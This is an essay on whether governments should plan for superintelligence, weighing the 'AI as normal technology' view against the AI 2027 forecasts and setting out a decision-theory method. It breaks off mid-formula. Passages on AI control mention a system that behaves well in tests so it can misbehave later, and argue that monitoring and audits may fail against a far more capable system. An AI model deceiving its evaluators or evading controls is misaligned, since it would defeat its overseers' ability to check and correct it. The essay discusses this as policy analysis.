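# Planning for superintelligence or ignoring it: how a society could decide, and what preparation would involve

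## What superintelligence means and which choices a society has

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as research, engineering, law, medicine and strategy. No such system existed at the end of 2026. Some of the world's largest companies were trying to build one, and experts disagreed about whether they would succeed within a few years, within several decades or at all. A society can plan in case they succeed, try to slow or stop them, or ignore the issue.

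### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence: AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that have beaten people for years at a single task, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets AGI slightly lower, at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The study also points out that machine ability is uneven. Current models already surpass humans in many respects and fail in others, so the first system to reach the human level everywhere will be far above it in some areas.

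Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with people doing less and less of the work. It comes in degrees, and a model that helps engineers write code or produces training data for its successor already does a little of it. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* applies it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

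An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The reasoning behind it is arithmetic. If capability *C* grows at a rate *kC*, where *k* is a constant, it doubles in a fixed time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If more capable systems also do AI research faster, so that *C* grows at a rate *kC*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third three, and the endless series of doublings fits inside twenty-four months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and taken literally it reaches infinity on a particular date.

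No physical process does that. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before the date arrives, since each further advance may need more research effort and resources than the last. They regard the point where it bends as unknown. Even without an explosion, they estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available once better algorithms are counted, grows roughly tenfold a year. This combines yearly increases of about 1.5 times in hardware per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and three times in the efficiency of algorithms. Machine researchers could most directly speed up the improvement in algorithms. How much capability a given increase in effective compute produces is harder to estimate.

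### How far above human ability?

Writers on policy define superintelligence differently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word into public debate, requires a machine to outperform humans in general by a very wide margin. He and two colleagues later added a condition about effects. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances across many sectors, much faster than civilization now moves. Under that definition, a machine that scored extremely well on tests but could not transform an economy would not qualify.

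OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose a different comparison in a policy paper published on 6 April 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company means AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Chess shows why the AI help matters. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player working with a program could still beat a program alone; today the player adds very little. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which AI the humans may use. If they may use the system being tested, it must be so good that human help no longer improves it, which is a higher bar than outperforming humans who have only weaker tools. Goldman's own paraphrase leaves out the AI help and mentions only outperforming the smartest humans.

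Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the most demanding standard of the three. They reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of specialists working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. They specify 2010 because the humans could otherwise win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A single system in this sense might consist of millions of copies running at once. Software, unlike a brain, allows this because an operator can duplicate a program together with its memory, run it faster on better hardware and pass what one copy learns to the others. Genewein and colleagues add that even such a system would be neither omniscient nor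 omnipotent, because physics and the mathematics of computation would still limit it.

A machine could outperform the best lawyer at law, the best biologist at biology, and the best person in every other profession, yet still lose to a well-run institute of ten thousand biologists. It would be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense, because it outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but it would fall short of the Google DeepMind standard. Whether it met OpenAI's standard would depend on how well the biologist does with good software. If a legislature used the word in a statute without defining it, or a company promised to stop before reaching superintelligence, people could dispute which definition applied, and those definitions could be years of development apart.

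### Where the planning question came from

In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

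Bostrom opened his 2014 book with a fable about that proviso. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides that a tame owl would make life much easier and resolves to find an egg or an abandoned chick. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can come afterwards, and they fly off to search. The two or three who stay behind to work on taming soon find it difficult to practise without an owl, and they worry that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

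The sparrows who stayed faced a difficulty that recurs whenever anyone plans for a technology that does not yet exist. Early work may be misdirected because there is nothing to test it on, but work that starts later may come too late. One response is deferral, which means leaving a problem for later in the expectation that advanced and trustworthy AI will help solve it. That position is more considered than the flock's, but it depends heavily on the AI being trustworthy.

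Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who wrote the first version of their paper in 2016, shifted the question from how to design machines to how governments should act. They assumed, without arguing that it was likely, that superintelligence would arrive this century, and asked what good policy would look like if it did. They invited readers who rejected the assumption to treat the work as an intellectual exercise. Because people disagree about what policy is for, they looked for directions of change that would make sense from many starting points, rather than a single end goal, and called the result a "vector field". For example, one citizen may think economic equality is a central aim of the state and another may think it is minor, but both can ask whether they should care about it more, less or differently in a world where machines do almost all the work.

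Bostrom and colleagues sorted their conclusions under four headings. Efficiency concerns the total size of the benefits and the avoidance of catastrophe; allocation concerns who gets what; population concerns the creation and treatment of new beings, including digital minds; and process concerns how well those in charge make decisions. The considerations can conflict, even under one heading. People now alive have a reason to want superintelligence soon, because it could bring enormous gains in health and lifespan, but they also have a reason to want it built slowly and carefully, because of the danger of destruction. Competition between developers can make them less careful. Bostrom and colleagues left decision-makers to weigh early benefits according to their own values.

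### Ignoring and engaging

A government can ignore superintelligence through inattention or deliberate disregard. Inattention means ignoring it without having decided to. A finance ministry is inattentive if it projects pension costs to 2060 without anyone thinking to question the assumption that people will earn wages much as they do today. Deliberate disregard means deciding, for stated reasons, not to base policy on the prospect of superintelligence. The same ministry might examine the matter and agree with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" to which societies can adapt as they go. The two projections could be identical, but only the second would come with reasons that somebody can later check.

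A society can engage through preparation, pacing or prohibition. Preparation means changing institutions, laws, skills or stockpiles now so that the transition goes better if it comes. The transition is the period in which AI takes over most of the cognitive work that humans now do to run society. OpenAI's April paper gives an example of preparation, according to The Decoder, in which unemployment benefits, cash assistance and training vouchers expand automatically when indicators of disruption cross set thresholds, and shrink again when conditions settle. Such an indicator is a signpost, meaning an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that triggers a review or a planned action.

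Pacing means slowing or staging AI development so that safety work and society can keep up, for example by requiring developers to pass a safety inspection before each larger training run. Prohibition means forbidding the building of superintelligence, temporarily or permanently. A government can combine these approaches, as would a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. A government that expects superintelligence but sees no way, or no good reason, to delay it can also choose preparation alone.

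People who disagree about superintelligence may still support some of the same measures. Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from harm without having predicted its exact form. A household with a torch, a camping stove and a week's food can cope with a flood, a power cut or a strike. A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whether or not superintelligence arrives, just as a leaking roof is worth mending even if the forecast storm never comes. Some measures that build resilience are also no-regret measures, but others are not. The household's food costs money and takes up space, and if no emergency ever comes, the family may reasonably wish it had bought less.

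Lock-in occurs when a decision or arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. For example, a country can't easily change which side of the road it drives on, because its cars, junctions and drivers' habits all come to depend on it. Sweden changed sides in 1967, after about four years of preparation. With AI, the arrangement that causes most concern is a handover, in which real decision-making power passes from people to AI systems. This could happen deliberately, through a law or a contract, or without anyone deciding on it, as officials and managers approve machine recommendations that they no longer have the time or knowledge to question.

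### Late 2026

Measurements from November 2026 show rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic's scores on a composite index of tests had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. It attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted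 most of the evidence its examiners found most informative, so outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty. On 20 November METR updated its best-known chart, which tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. That length had been doubling every four months in the original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, its staff judged none of them useful.

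By then the debate had spread beyond specialists. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. On 3 November the Democrats, who had been promising tighter rules on AI, won both houses of the US Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, though voters passed more than thirty measures to restrict data centres. These measures are an uncertain guide to national opinion, since 21 were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules (Cato Institute, *Three Things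 the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*). A September poll gives a clearer picture, with 64% of Americans saying that AI was developing "too fast". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports the poll and the main proposals before Congress in early December: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and compulsory reporting of incidents. Lawmakers had not yet agreed which of them to put into a final bill.

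## Deciding whether superintelligence belongs in policy at all

A member of Congress could vote for safety standards, outside evaluation and incident reports without expecting superintelligence. The harder question is whether the prospect of superintelligence should change any law or budget that ordinary concerns about AI would not. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the fullest argument that it should not. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. Despite the title, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades and with people and institutions in control.

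### The case for deliberate disregard

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require new laws and ways of organising work. A leap in invention does little to shorten the later stages. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

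Caution slows the process further where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques several decades old. A more complex sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn from the road because each round of practice put people at risk, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

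Narayanan and Kapoor think that policy should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have more power because of their tools and knowledge. On this view, a catastrophe requires two steps. Greater capability must give AI systems more power, and that power must then lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely and propose limiting the power it brings.

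They also doubt that AI can become much more capable than people who use AI. This comes close to denying that anything could meet OpenAI's definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with humans who have AI to help them. They argue that chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. Many important tasks, they say, contain irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no amount of thinking can predict, and trained people already come near the limit of what can be predicted. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

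If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, controlling AI resembles other engineering problems. Having a person approve every action would lose most of the benefit of automation, and trusting the system's own judgment would be reckless, but many methods lie between the two. An operator can audit a system before use, monitor it in use, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when a measurement leaves a safe range. Organisations also tend to test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones, so a robot that shoplifts when asked to get paperclips as quickly as possible would not be put in charge of a factory. An AI that behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later would pass these early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and they expect AI to help people detect it.

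Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument that even a small chance of disaster justifies large precautions, because they think nobody can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Such an estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and they say AI catastrophe has neither. They call the risk speculative because further research might show that it is zero. Astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to a principle from political philosophy, that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle also raises an objection to building a possibly dangerous machine, since the company that builds it imposes on everyone a gamble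 that reasonable people reject.

The last step is to consider the harm that precautions can do. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would help if superintelligence were coming, because governments could watch a handful of developers. If AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation gives a few companies control of something valuable, makes thousands of products depend on the same models and their flaws, and shuts out independent safety researchers. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training costs fell. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with controlling nuclear weapons, which has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and at times military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent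 physical bottleneck for AI.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience. To reduce uncertainty, governments should fund research on how people actually misuse AI, require reports on its use and failures, tell researchers what evidence would help, and count the information a policy would produce as one of its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the resilience measures into four groups, three of which consist of no-regret measures: protecting democratic foundations such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

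Governments have to choose whether to adopt the fourth group of measures. Open models, wide access for defenders and competition among several regulators would make a normal technology safer, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously, with readiness to change course. Their position is therefore a moderate form of deliberate disregard, in which governments do not build policy around superintelligence but should keep watching for it.

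The four groups also show why compromise can fail. A ministry might release open models to encourage competition and restrict chip exports to limit proliferation, but each policy would partly undo the other.

### Would self-improvement run away?

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They do not think that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

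In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass humans. I. J. Good's argument shows only that a better designer can design something better still. It doesn't show how much better, and each round could bring a smaller gain than the last. Thorstad thinks that such a striking claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

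One premise Thorstad disputes is that research stays about equally hard as it proceeds. Good ideas often become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can move no faster than its slowest essential part, that physical limits and scarce resources eventually constrain growth, and that rapid growth in computing power has tended to produce much slower growth in performance.

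Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies the research output of AI systems by *g*, and each successive doubling requires *f* times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of *f*/*g* every round, so each doubling takes less time than the last if *f* is smaller than *g*, and more time if *f* is larger.

Bloom's figure covers roughly twenty doublings, so the research needed rose by about 16% each time, and *f* was about 1.16. If doubling capability also doubled research output, *g* would be 2 and growth would accelerate strongly, so harder ideas alone would not prevent an explosion. But if a doubling in computing power raised research output by only 10%, *g* would be 1.1 and progress would slow down. Nobody knows these numbers for AI research, and chips may be a poor guide to them. Progress also depends on the slowest part of the process. If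 half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed.

Thorstad gives good reason to doubt a long, accelerating run of self-improvement. His argument is weaker against a short run, which might be enough to take a system from the level of good researchers to well above the best. It also doesn't rule out a slower route, since the computing power behind AI is growing through ordinary investment. A government could accept his conclusion and still expect superintelligence by mid-century.

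### Replies from the authors of *AI 2027*

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, algorithms improve one and a half times as fast as they would without AI. They improve three times as fast in January 2027 and about fifty times as fast by that September, and superintelligence follows within months. The authors chose 2027 as a plausible year, though most of them thought a somewhat later date was more likely.

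*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, first disputes their view of whose adoption of AI matters. Hospitals and courts adopt AI cautiously, but in *AI 2027* the decisive users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model on the day it is finished. It faces little regulation, employs the people who know the technology best, and has a strong commercial reason to hurry. Slow adoption in medicine or law would not prevent AI self-improvement inside a laboratory, although it may limit what the resulting system can do outside.

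This reply is the most damaging because it is consistent with almost everything the history of electricity shows. The pace of past technologies depended on how quickly users reorganised, which could take decades, and dynamos did not design better dynamos. But if AI research becomes the main use of AI, the inventor and the user are the same firm, and progress may not depend on other users reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system must still learn from the world and acquire power in it. Forty years of slow electrification offer little evidence about whether a highly capable system could get around those requirements.

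The two sides also interpret ordinary AI adoption differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. Many of the other uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The gap between the two figures is too wide for enthusiasm alone to explain, and it suggests that surveys of AI use are not very informative unless they specify the task and how often people do it.

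The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in months, and argues that self-driving cars needed decades because current AI learns inefficiently from experience, which need not remain true. It makes a similar objection to the idea that human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were at that limit, but amateur "superforecasters" later beat them, and teams of superforecasters then did better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports their view, because people improved by adopting better methods and tools, and will adopt AI in the same way. It is still unclear whether people will continue to add anything when they work with AI, since in chess they stopped doing so within a couple of decades.

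The AI Futures Project accepts the ordinary controls for AI near the human level, where they provide more time. It thinks that against a far more capable adversary, they would work about as well as a strong password against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still investigate whether their own staff are loyal, because no technical barrier makes loyalty irrelevant. The comparison is persuasive if such an adversary exists, but it does not show that one will.

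Its reply on speculative risk doesn't depend on that assumption. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of such a war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic because it required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China, and waiting for proof was the wrong policy. Critics can fairly point to scares that came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the AI Futures Project itself mentions. But such scares don't refute the project's point that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as though the danger were absent. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest response is that the remedies are uncertain too,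 and that a remedy such as nonproliferation could make matters worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan recount that Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with them that AI is transforming the economy slowly, but thinks its dangers in computer security and biology may call for extraordinary government action. They concede part of his point, since an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't support their argument about misuse, which depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

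### What both sides accept

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, looking for firm disagreements about the near future, and found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three people who wrote *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Its central concept is strong AGI, defined as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything that humans do, faster and more cheaply. This definition is more demanding than the usual one for AGI and comes close to describing superintelligence.

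The two camps agree that AI will behave broadly as a normal technology before strong AGI, and that AI will not do so if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. The skeptics accept that their framework would have failed in that case. The two camps therefore disagree on a factual question, whether strong AGI will come and how soon. In their statement in *Asterisk*, they also say that they expect it probably won't arrive before 2029, and that by then AI might exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but still sometimes fail to book a flight.

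They also agree on a good deal of policy. Alignment is unsolved, and current training leaves flaws that tests often miss, so developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. No current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. Companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments should employ people who understand the technology. The spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good. Both sides would regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous and want governments to watch for one, even though the skeptics do not expect it to happen.

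If both theories predict a fairly ordinary world until about 2029, then ordinary wages, cautious hospitals and unreliable assistants before that date do not favor either theory, and neither do high benchmark scores. A government that waits for the economy to look abnormal may learn which theory is right only after the fastest part of the change has begun.

### The record to late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions should be more informative. They predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people and models on the same questions. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, and the institute's trend line showed the best models matching them around the end of 2026. A clear and lasting AI lead over expert teams with good software would refute the prediction, but matching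 superforecasters would not.

The prediction about persuasion is in more doubt. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with cash for correct answers. Either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer, and the humans earned a bonus if they succeeded. The model was more persuasive in both cases, so the people it misled lost more money. However, the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz-takers did not know that they were acting against their interests. Contests in debating or fundraising would leave a similar doubt, since Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction is hard to test because it would be unethical for experimenters to talk people into serious harm.

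On the whole, AI adoption looks like that of a normal technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the standards of the field, but in May 2026 Thompson still found American growth and unemployment consistent with a normal technology. Adoption by firms supports the argument about the economy, but it is weak evidence about laboratories, where *AI 2027* predicts the change will start.

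METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's test scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before bears directly on that question. *AI 2027* forecast that research would go one and a half times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast at the start of 2027. METR's estimate tracks test scores and the forecast tracks the improvement of algorithms, so the resemblance proves little. The estimate is consistent with both the forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because both camps agreed that partial automation would speed research up without transforming it. A figure that kept rising year after year would separate the two views.

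Other evidence suggests that the hardest parts of research still need people. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with checkable answers, whereas a scientist must often decide which question is promising and when to give up on an approach. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper, a team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the graders rejected both pieces of work. METR's staff were similarly disappointed with the evaluations that models designed for them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have been harsh because they had just answered the same questions themselves. The test is still closer to real research than a coding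 benchmark is.

Companies' demonstrations need the same caution. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google released neither the code nor the logs, and that operating systems written by students are easy to find online and copy. They also accepted that the run added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

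Narayanan has adjusted his emphasis as the evidence came in. *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), an abstract for one of his talks, treats the automation of most cognitive labour as a possibility worth taking seriously. Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, and explained why recursive self-improvement did not worry him much. Because of that condition, a society that leaves superintelligence out of its policy still needs somebody to watch for a discontinuity.

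### What forecasters are forecasting

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they refer to different events. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave even odds that, by 2047, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. In a similar survey in 2022, the two dates were 13 and 48 years later, respectively.

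| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies, according to the joint statement | Automated AI research and superintelligence | 2027 or 2028 |
| Three *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | Strong AGI, matching top humans at virtually everything | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus forecasters, reported in April 2025 | Parity with humans on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science | 95% chance by 2040 |
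| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many jobs in which humans still outperform the best AI | For at least 50 years |

The companies have a commercial interest in predicting early dates. The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later during 2025, from medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031, which suggests the forecasters are honest but is also a reason not to read much into any single year. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the Metaculus question because exam performance does not predict whether AI can replace a professional. The survey of researchers is the broadest evidence here, but its answers are three years old, and expertise in building AI does not necessarily make someone good at predicting its progress.

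The table shows that informed people expect something like superintelligence within the planning period of a pension fund or a power station, and that skeptics have an argument against them but not a consensus. It does not provide a reliable probability. The *AI 2027* group went further in July 2026 and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which sets no such date but calls for work on incentives and institutions for an economy transformed by AI.

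### A checklist for disregard

Believing that AI will spread slowly is not enough to justify leaving superintelligence out of policy. A reader who favours disregard should also be able to accept the following:

- Self-improvement in a laboratory will stall well before superintelligence, or obstacles outside the laboratory will hold back even a system that gets there.
- People equipped with AI will stay roughly level with the best AI acting alone, at least in activities that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion and computer security.
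- Audits, monitoring and limited access will work on the most capable systems even if alignment remains unsolved, and companies in a hurry will use them.
- Signs that AI has stopped being normal will reach governments early enough for them to respond, including signs from inside private companies.
- Measures aimed specifically at superintelligence would do more harm in a normal world than they would prevent in an abnormal one, once the cost of preparing in vain is counted.
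- Policies that suit normal AI, such as releasing open models, will leave room to change course, even though nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

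## Working out how much preparation is worth

A government that can neither accept nor reject all the conditions for ignoring superintelligence still has to pass a budget. It can do so without agreeing on how likely superintelligence is if it knows the probability at which its choice would change.

### Two worlds and three policies

Suppose that superintelligence either arrives within about ten years or does not. A government can ignore the prospect, take only no-regret measures, or prepare fully. No-regret measures might include better computer security in hospitals and early warning of epidemics. Full preparation adds measures that are useful only if superintelligence arrives, such as a standby income scheme for most of the workforce. The figures below are invented to show the method. Losses are totals for the decade, measured in units of 1% of a year's national income, and a negative loss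 is a gain.

| Policy | Loss if superintelligence arrives | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at a 10% chance | Expected loss at a 30% chance | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| No-regret measures only | 80 | −2 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 40 |
| Full preparation | 40 | 8 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 10 |

Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving, full preparation has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 8, or 17.6. Compared with no-regret measures alone, full preparation leads to a loss 10 units higher if superintelligence doesn't arrive and 40 units lower if it does. The two policies therefore have the same expected loss at a probability of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. The government should prepare fully if the probability is higher than that, and stop at no-regret measures if it is lower.

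Ignoring the prospect is never the best policy in this table, because no-regret measures are by definition worth taking whether or not superintelligence arrives. The hard part is checking that a measure qualifies, since it has to do more good than the next best use of the same money and officials, which is a stricter test than being useful. A major advantage of taking every measure that passes is that people who disagree about superintelligence can apply the rule together. Leaving this option out of the debate can also lead to a worse choice. Full preparation has a lower expected loss than ignoring the prospect above a probability of about 12%, so at 15% a government that considered only those two would prepare fully, although no-regret measures alone would have a lower expected loss than either.

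Regret is the difference between what a policy loses and what the best policy for the outcome that occurs would have lost. If superintelligence arrives, a government that ignored it loses 100 when it could have lost 40, so its regret is 60. Someone with no idea of the probability might choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret, which here means full preparation. No-regret measures are worth taking whether or not superintelligence arrives, but a government that takes only those may still have large regret if it does. The weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probability, so it gives the same answer whether the chance of superintelligence is one in a million or one in two.

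The break-even probability depends heavily on how well preparation works. If full preparation reduced the loss only to 70, it would save 10 units more than no-regret measures, rather than 40 more, and the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 50%. Two ministers with the same forecast could therefore reasonably vote differently if one doubts the programme will work as well as the other expects.

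### Jones's model

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation with estimates in place of invented numbers. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will develop advanced AI and that it brings a one-off risk of killing everyone, about ten years from now. A representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing that risk. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good in the shops. This gives the formula

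*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

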